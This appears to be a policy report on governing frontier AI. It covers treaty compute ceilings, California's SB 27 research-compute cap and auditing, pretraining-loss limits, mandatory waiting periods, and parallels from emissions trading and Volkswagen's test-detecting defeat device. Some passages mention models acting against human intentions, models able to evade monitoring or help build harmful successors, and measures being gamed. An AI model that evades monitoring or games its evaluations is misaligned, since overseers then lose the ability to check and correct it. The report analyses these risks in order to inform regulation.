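Keep the Future Human counts all the compute that contributed to a model. It adds fine-tuning to the original training, and it includes the training of the larger teacher in a distilled model's total. The European Commission leaves the teacher's training out. Trials that people reject do not count. Counting this way prevents developers from staying under the ceiling by dividing their work into stages. But if a company used the full 10^27 FLOP allowed to train a teacher, any model distilled from it would be illegal, however small and weak.

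The count also stops wherever a human has made a "significant change" to the input. Much training text now comes from other models, so whether a great deal of compute is counted could depend on how much human editing qualifies as significant.

The treaty must also deal with existing models, many of which are already above its ceiling. Scher and colleagues would limit further post-training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. That is about 200 times what the Allen Institute for AI used for one stage of adapting Llama 3.1 405B, but much less than the roughly 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP that DeepSeek used to teach R1 to reason. The limit would therefore have allowed the Allen Institute's adaptation but blocked the training that greatly improved DeepSeek's mathematics scores. As post-training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to achieve more within the limit.

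### Relocation and secret state projects

Critics of ceilings doubt that anyone could enforce them worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they estimate that it might take a couple of years for a developer elsewhere to catch up. These are rough guesses, though the first is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail by seven months. California's moratorium is easier to evade, since a company might move the forbidden research to another state.

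The treaty addresses this by controlling chips as well as training. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the approval requirement begins, and about five years to reach the ceiling. Spreading training over many small sites would weaken this protection.

Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, followed by sanctions if they pursued superintelligence. In an extreme case, coalition members might disrupt a project. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that this could require military force and that leaders might be unwilling to use it.

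A secret government project would be harder to deal with than a company that broke the rules, because the government responsible for enforcement would be the offender. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. They may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, even if they are complying, so it would be hard to tell from a refusal whether a state was cheating.

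Proponents of a treaty point to the START agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their mutual distrust. They also argue that a secret project would need scarce researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden work, so intelligence agencies might notice if many of the best ones disappeared. The nuclear comparison is more helpful on the politics of inspection than on the technology, because an AI model, unlike a warhead, can be copied onto a hard drive.

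### When a ceiling still binds

A training ceiling works only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit are safe. *The Closing Window*, whose author works at the same institute as Scher, lists fifteen developments that could undermine such a system. It classes four as reversible: tampering with chip monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal of inspections, and weak enforcement. It classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

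These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that governments can recover from a political failure more easily than from a technical one. A later government can accept inspectors its predecessor turned away, but once engineers have found a more efficient way to train a model, they will still know how to do it.

Better algorithms could quickly make the treaty's chip limit too loose. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. After three years, even one H100 would be too many. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the team considers undesirable even if it were possible.

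The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose AI as well as training. Authorities would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, while inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. The team concedes that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea", but the alternative is to keep lowering the ceiling. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take less than the 10^22 approval threshold in a little over four years. *The Closing Window* cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, at which rate this would take about 13 months.

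The first condition probably still holds for the most capable models. Nesov guesses that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's ceiling. That margin will shrink unless research restrictions work.

A ceiling may come too late, because it does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. The treaty lets people keep running current models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. That assumption was easier to accept in November 2025, before Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. *The Closing Window* also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a harmful successor. If any current model meets that test, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Controlling who runs a model is much harder, since it might need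 only a handful of chips.

### Incumbents and the concentration of power

The oldest objection to licensing is that it protects companies that already have licences. Altman's 2023 proposal drew this suspicion because OpenAI led the market. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and a long wait for approval, while a start-up may run out of money before it gets a licence. Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers, and a high threshold would exempt most of them.

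Keep the Future Human similarly replies that developers using less than a tenth of the ceiling, or an even smaller share, could avoid the strictest liability by supplying a credible compute estimate. Discussing California's AB 1 and its companion bill, Mowshowitz argues that rules restricting only frontier developers disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The argument is more convincing for limits on research than for licences, because a licence is valuable to a company whose rivals cannot get one. Still, the largest companies do not always want licensing. In May 2025 Altman told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

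A low ceiling would take away incumbents' advantage in computing power for new models, since everyone would have the same limit. But the draft treaty lets incumbents keep running the models they have already trained. A newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP could not lawfully repeat the training runs behind those models, so their owners might face little competition until algorithms improved enough to close the gap.

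A licensing authority can also become dependent on the companies it supervises. It would have to hire from a small pool of experts, many of whom work for those companies or hope to. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for this reason. In Aguirre's scheme, the chip seller would by default issue the permissions to use its chips, although it earns more when customers train more. His Keep the Future Human suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties, which would make it harder for any one of them to approve a run improperly.

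Other critics worry that governments would have too much power, because officials who can track chips, interview researchers and switch off training could use those abilities against political opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan carries this risk, but reply that without a treaty, control of a superintelligence might fall to one to ten people, with little public oversight. To limit abuse, they propose shared international control, narrowly defined powers and public reporting.

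The strength of this reply depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it soon may accept intrusive monitoring to prevent it, while someone who doubts it will see a new surveillance system with little benefit. The treaty also concentrates power in the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council and could therefore change limits that bind every other country in the treaty. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as a way to respond quickly when the technology changes, and they expect to add other powerful states as needed.

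## Limits on research compute and on pretraining loss

A ceiling on training runs does little to limit the many smaller experiments through which companies find better algorithms. Those experiments became central to the debate in 2026, as concern grew about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. His call raised the question of how to measure that pace (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

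The size of the largest training run was no longer a convincing measure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs would bring the next advances, while the main companies were turning to reasoning methods. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train strengthened the case for another measure. By December the main proposals used either pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text, or the share of a company's compute that goes into improving AI.

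### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Under the bill, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

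The bill would also cap the share of compute that a company devotes to building more capable AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap specifically on recursive self-improvement, while Mowshowitz describes proportional limits on AI research and development. A cap limited to self-improvement might not cover experiments that human researchers design and run.

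Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both the cap and the waiting period every quarter. It could require companies to devote a minimum share of compute to reducing risks, but only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options.

Early accounts of the bill give no percentage for the cap. Becker said that it would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, without naming them, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have a year earlier, when he would have worried that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He reports that Roon, an OpenAI employee, supports other provisions but has doubts about fractional compute caps.

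A fixed percentage cap on research compute would allow more research as a developer's total compute grew. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 66 of them for research. A 20 per cent cap would cut its research to 20 units. If its total compute then grew 3.4-fold in a year, the rate Kumar and Manning used for AI as a whole, the same cap would allow 68 units, slightly more than before the cap. The developer would still be slowed, since it could have used 224 units at its original share, but the state would need to keep lowering the percentage to hold research compute steady.

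A proportional cap also favours companies with many customers. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with 300 units of compute could use 60 for research, while a competitor with 100 could use only 20. Either could lawfully raise its allowance by cutting prices and serving more people. This form of avoidance is expensive, because each extra unit of research requires four more units of other work.

### Auditing a company's use of compute

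A cap on research compute can be enforced only if outsiders can find out what a company's chips are doing. Three weeks before Becker introduced his bill, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a procedure for checking this.

Each company would log all its computing work in chip-hours. For a research job, the log would identify the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. It would record which AI agent, if any, had started the job and what further jobs it launched. For customer work, the log would include the model and whether the results fed back into training. It would keep the text of conversations unless the company had agreed with the customer not to retain it.

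The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the work into categories, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware was idle. Dean and Larsen give this example for a company that is not pacing itself.

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
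| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen put capabilities work without pacing at 66 per cent of compute, which includes both capabilities research and the customer work used in training. In their example with pacing, this share falls to 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent. The company could therefore slow its research while keeping its chips busy and earning money from them.

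The company would publish its allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. At first, these reports could be part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible to a channel where misreporting carries real liability, such as the company's financial disclosures.

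Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, drawn with probability proportional to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in this category belonged to capabilities research, 30 independent draws would include at least one misclassified project about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be about 45 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was misclassified.

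Dean and Larsen do not think this basic procedure is robust enough for an actual slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, one that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities research might be using 26 per cent, which is 30 per cent more than it reported. The European Commission also accepts a 30 per cent error in estimates of training compute. The 6 per cent figure is the designers' own estimate for a system that is still a proposal.

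### What counts as capabilities research

The hardest part of the audit is deciding what each job is for. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The category covers training, experiments with algorithms, generating and filtering data, and the internal use of AI models to help with any of these. They acknowledge that they cannot define it precisely and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from work that falls outside it.

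This count is much broader than the training-compute totals in current law. The European Commission leaves out abandoned experiments and the training of separate reward models, but both would normally count as capabilities research here. A developer would gain nothing by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones, because they would all count against the same allowance.

However, the broad definition could discourage some useful safety work. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers or successful actions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this stage of training teaches models to be honest and harmless as well as to solve science problems and write code. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, a project that improved both honesty and coding would count towards the cap.

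A narrower definition would create a different problem under SB 27. If a company could call the same project risk mitigation, it would use less of its capabilities allowance and come closer to the minimum share for safety. The managers who classify the work might sincerely believe that it was mainly about safety, and Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification can happen without deliberate deception. They are also concerned about leakage through research on computers outside the company's own accounts, which a complete log of its own chips would not reveal.

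Better algorithms also weaken a cap on research compute. If researchers learn to get the same information from half as many chip-hours, a 20 per cent quota allows twice as much research. Pretraining loss is meant to capture some of these gains, because it measures what training achieved rather than the computation used.

### How pretraining loss works

During pre-training, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is

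loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 per cent. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, about 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.5 here, so the model's uncertainty is roughly that of an even choice among two and a half tokens. A better model that gave each correct token 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

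Developers measure loss on text that the model did not see during training. Lower loss is better, so a limit on loss sets a minimum. Developers can measure loss during training, while safety tests of a finished model have to wait until training ends, so a developer could stop training as loss approached the limit.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt shared safety limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

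To support the proposal, he published the losses of OpenAI's own models on a fixed set of the company's internal code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76, and would reach about 50 per cent between 0.68 and 0.70.

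Pretraining loss is a better measure than training compute in one respect, because better data and algorithms lower the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. For this reason, an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute". The comment appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. A company that trained very efficiently could stay below 10^26 FLOP but would still have to report a low loss.

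Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Cutting loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. Safety researchers who had planned on the earlier rate would have far less time than they expected before the next milestone.

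The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this kind of problem might explain the curve's shape. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase considers that unlikely.

Even if the measurements are sound, it is hard to decide where to set a limit. Du (2024) concluded from earlier experiments that lower loss can bring abilities researchers could not have predicted from models with higher loss. OpenAI can now report that its mathematics results began at a loss of about 0.76, but this does not establish the loss at which a model would become able to escape monitoring.

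### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One weakness of a limit on pretraining loss is that the loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures.

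| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher than 3.5 Sonnet with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

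The scores come from a competitor's internal index, but they look reasonable. GPT-4.5's score of 137 almost matches the 137.2 it received on Epoch AI's separate index. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 support the view that OpenAI built one from the other, which would leave few confounding differences between them.

OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Yet capability scores rose faster from April 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links partly to reinforcement learning. Someone who followed only the loss would have noticed no comparable acceleration until 2026. In this respect, loss is a worse measure than the European compute total, which at least counts the operations a developer uses for reinforcement learning.

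Kaplan also objected that companies could change the measured loss without changing the model's capability. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he thought adjustments to training could worsen it at almost no cost. Developers normally want good test results, but under a loss limit they would benefit from bad ones.

A model's loss also depends on how its software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total error on a passage of 1,000 tokens is 900, giving a loss of 0.90. If another model divides the same passage into 900 tokens and makes the same total error, its loss is 1.00. The two predict the passage equally well, but their losses differ by almost four times as much as those of GPT-4.5 and o3. Regulators could avoid this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would still have to agree on a test set, since OpenAI and Anthropic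 each use their own code. oaoage notes that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the levels.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining loss would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. While the limit was in place, companies could also find better training methods, as Lorica notes, and then advance quickly once it was lifted.

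These are strong arguments against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan wants to keep loss and add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how heavily to weight pretraining loss. Both companies have now published data they used to keep secret.

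A cap on research compute could reduce the shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning that Kaplan fears, because both would count towards the same allowance. Measuring pre-training loss could reveal some of the efficiency gains that a compute cap misses. Neither limit would catch more efficient reinforcement learning, so regulators would still need to test finished models.

### Amodei's speed limit

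In an essay on 30 November, Amodei returned to pacing and proposed a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the essay, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

A waiting period gives staff time to examine a model before it influences its successors, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what share of a company's work is capabilities research or to calculate a comparable loss. Dean and Larsen's logs would record which models the company used internally and which research jobs those models launched, which could help auditors check compliance.

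A 14-day wait would not slow current development much. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chart includes unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. If these were successive generations, a new one arrived about every six and a half weeks. Stopping all research during each wait would lengthen that cycle by only about a third, and in practice researchers could keep using the previous model. The delay would matter more if AI systems began producing their successors much faster. If a new generation arrived every two weeks, a 14-day stop would halve the pace.

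The new avoidance problem is deciding when an updated model counts as new. If a small update restarted the wait, companies would have a reason to postpone even safety fixes. If it did not, they could keep making small updates without ever triggering the wait. The same problem would arise under SB 27, though its quarterly reviews would let the Office of Emergency Services change the length of the wait.

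Amodei had suggested in September that governments might limit the compute used for capabilities research, or block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safety and security measures. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer instead of merely slowing them down. A qualified government agency would run the system and could stop an internal training run as well as a release.

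OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would raise these limits as safeguards improved. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh finds no government role, waiting period or enforcement in OpenAI's proposal, so crossing a limit would break only a voluntary commitment, whereas it would break the law under Amodei's plan or SB 27.

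## What happened under emissions caps and vehicle limits

No government has yet enforced a cap on research compute, a loss limit or a waiting period, so their effects are still disputed. But environmental regulators have limited measured quantities since the 1970s, and economists have studied how companies responded. Some of these rules cut pollution faster and more cheaply than expected. Others paid factories to produce a waste gas, or rewarded carmakers for laboratory results that their cars did not match on the road.

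### How cap and trade works

Under cap and trade, a government limits the total emissions of a group of companies and issues a matching number of permits, called allowances. A company must give up one allowance for each ton it emits. It can sell spare allowances, and most schemes let it save (or "bank") them for later years.

Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tons and the government issues 60 one-ton allowances to each. The first can cut its emissions for $100 a ton and the second for $500. If each cuts 40 tons, the total cost is $24,000. If the first cuts 80 tons and sells 40 allowances to the second, the total cost is $8,000. Total emissions are 120 tons either way, so trading lowers the cost of the cut but doesn't change its size.

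### The Acid Rain Program

In the 1970s the United States set limits on sulphur dioxide in the air around power stations. Electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high, which carried the gas away from the area. It came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles downwind. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, conclude that acid rain was largely a result of companies complying with these limits.

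The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, counts the tons leaving the chimney, so building a taller chimney does not help a company comply. It began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting coal-fired units. From 2000 it limited about 3,200 units to 8.95 million tons of new allowances a year, half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program*, existing units are covered if they serve generators above 25 megawatts, but new ones are covered whatever their size. A company therefore could not avoid the cap by building new plants just under 25 megawatts.

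Each power station has to measure its emissions continuously and send the government hourly figures every quarter. The rules also prescribe how to fill gaps in the data. Companies have 60 days after the end of the year to obtain enough allowances. A company that falls short pays $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and must also surrender allowances to make up the difference.

In the 1990s an allowance usually cost less than $200. At $150, a company that emitted 1,000 tons without allowances would save $150,000. If caught, it would pay $2 million and still have to hand over the allowances. Cheating would be profitable only if the chance of detection were below about 7 per cent. A working monitor in the chimney raises that chance to close to 100 per cent. Schmalensee and Stavins report nearly complete compliance, and EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* shows that every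 facility held enough allowances in 2022.

The table combines Schmalensee and Stavins's figures with a later one from EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2023).

| Year | Sulphur dioxide from power stations, million tons | Compared with the 8.95 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 15.9 | 178% |
| 2004 | 10.2 | 114% |
| 2010 | 5.1 | 57% |
| 2021 | 0.94 | 10% |

Emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, even though coal-fired generation rose by 25 per cent. The 2004 total legally exceeded the cap because companies were using allowances they had banked. In 1995 the first group of units had emitted almost 40 per cent less than allowed.

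The program deserves less credit for the later falls in emissions. Once the cap was nearly ten times as high as actual emissions, it no longer limited them. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* attributes the total reduction of more than 95 per cent partly to newer regulations and changes in the energy industry. Pollution kept falling even though the allowance market had virtually collapsed by 2012, after court decisions and new rules made allowances less useful.

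Estimates of how much money the program saved vary widely. Schmalensee and Stavins put the saving at between 15 and 90 per cent, depending on which conventional regulation the program is compared with. The cost was low partly because of luck. Congress had deregulated rail freight before 1990, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the east. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues compared the program with a uniform emission standard that would have achieved the same total emissions in 2002, and found a saving of only $200 million that year.

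The benefits were much larger than the costs. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefit came from people breathing in fewer of the fine particles that sulphur dioxide forms in the air. Congress had not expected this to be the main benefit. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected.

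Chan and colleagues calculated that trading made health damage in 2002 $2.1 billion higher than if every unit had kept to its own allowances. Total emissions complied with the law, but western units had sold allowances to eastern ones, which were upwind of more people.

### Europe's surplus of allowances

The European Union started its Emissions Trading System (ETS) for carbon dioxide in 2005, with a trial period through 2007. Each national government decided how many allowances its own companies would receive, mostly for free, and had little reliable data on their past emissions. Generous allocations helped a government's own industry but weakened the scheme for everyone.

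In late April 2006, several countries reported that their 2005 emissions had been well below expectations. The price of an allowance fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). By September 2007 it was about 10 cents, while contracts for delivery in December 2008 cost €20, according to Ifri's *Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase* (2007). Spare trial allowances were about to become worthless because companies could not carry them over into 2008.

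The surplus behind this collapse was small. Ellerman and Buchner's *Over-allocation or abatement?* (2008) found that emissions in the first two years were about 3 per cent below the number of allowances. If companies can't bank spare allowances, even a small surplus pushes the price towards zero, because every buyer can find a seller who has no other use for them.

Ellerman and Buchner point out that a company may have spare allowances because the government gave it too many or because it cut its emissions while the price was high, and that the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

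From 2008 companies could bank their allowances, so unused ones no longer became worthless at the end of each period. Another surplus still built up, because the recession reduced industrial output and companies bought large numbers of cheap foreign credits. By 2013 there were about 2 billion spare allowances, roughly a year's emissions, and the price was around €5.

The EU's main fix was the market stability reserve, which began operating in 2019. It holds allowances back from auction when too many are in circulation and releases some when supply is tight (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). The reserve normally withholds 24 per cent of the surplus each year, or 288 million allowances if 1.2 billion are in circulation. The EU has removed more than 3 billion allowances since 2023. Prices recovered to around €80 in 2022, and by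 2024 emissions under the system were about half their 2005 level, though subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to the fall.

Officials can loosen a cap as well as tighten it. The EU's emissions cap currently falls by 4.3 per cent a year and will fall by 4.4 per cent a year from 2028. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the decline to 3.7 per cent from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). It also proposed halving the reserve's intake rate to 12 per cent, citing the market's shrinking size, and letting companies keep free allowances for longer. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) reports that companies could use international credits again from 2036. In September, EU governments agreed their own position on amending the reserve, ahead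 of negotiations with the European Parliament, according to the Council of the EU's *Marktstabilitätsreserve* (2026).

### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The foreign credits came from projects outside the cap. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a factory in a developing country could earn a credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it avoided emitting. Companies in richer countries could use the credit instead of cutting their own emissions. Someone had to estimate how much the factory would otherwise have emitted, which was called the baseline.

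The most lucrative projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under Kyoto accounting, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. At that peak price, a factory could spend less than €11,700 to destroy a tonne of HFC-23 and sell the credits for about €280,000. Nineteen such projects earned over 540 million credits, around a third of all the credits the mechanism had issued.

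At these margins, a factory could profit from producing more waste. Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market specialist, examined the projects' own data in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* and found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

Stronger evidence comes from Russian plants under Joint Implementation, a related scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied plants that destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. In 2011 three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then produced more waste gas than ever, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The plants had a reason to produce the gas because the credits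 could be worth more than the cost of destroying it, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Researchers at Resources for the Future, an American think tank, were less critical of the HFC-23 projects in developing countries. Some factories had raised refrigerant production between 2001 and 2004, the years that determined their baselines, and later received too many credits. Other projects received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. That would limit the harm to the atmosphere, but Schneider's finding about incentives would still hold, because the factories that had inflated their baselines made money from it.

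The problem extended beyond industrial gases. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Because countries used these credits in place of domestic cuts, global emissions may have been about 600 million tonnes higher. Of the six largest project types they examined in detail, only one, cutting nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, had high environmental integrity overall. They recommended international oversight for any future scheme. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

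### Whether industry moved abroad

Carbon leakage occurs when production moves from a country with a carbon price to one without. Findings depend partly on what researchers measure. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that countries with Kyoto commitments increased the carbon content of their imports from countries without them by about 8 per cent. But Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the European carbon price affected trade. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, tracked the emissions of multinational companies and found no sign that they had shifted emissions out of Europe.

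These reassuring results come largely from years when allowances were cheap and many factories received them for free, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen at €80 a tonne without free allowances. To protect the industries affected, the EU plans to replace their free allowances with a charge on the carbon content of certain imports. The Commission's July proposal would delay the end of those free allowances until 2038.

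Electricity generation can shift to uncapped regions more easily than cement production can. About ten northeastern US states cap carbon dioxide from their power stations under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, but they share power lines with states that do not. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy*, found that coal-fired generation fell inside the scheme while gas-fired generation rose in the surrounding region. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal, so total emissions could still fall, but by less than the participating states' own figures suggested.

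### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Carmakers must show that each new model meets pollution limits, and for decades the test took place only in a laboratory, on a fixed cycle of speeds. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected the test and ran the pollution controls properly only during it. When researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on ordinary roads in 2013, one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

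The company admitted the deception in September 2015. It affected about 590,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 per American car. It had already agreed in 2016 to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back or repairing cars. The university's researchers had not set out to investigate Volkswagen. Their study was for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that had hoped to show how clean American diesels were.

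A less dramatic gap developed between official and real carbon dioxide emissions in Europe. EU law limits the average emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells, based on official test results. The old test gave carmakers a lot of freedom in preparing the vehicle and setting up the equipment, and they made increasing use of it, mostly within the law. The ICCT compared official figures with drivers' fuel records and found that real emissions were about 9 per cent above the official value for cars sold in 2001, and 42 per cent above it for those sold in 2015.

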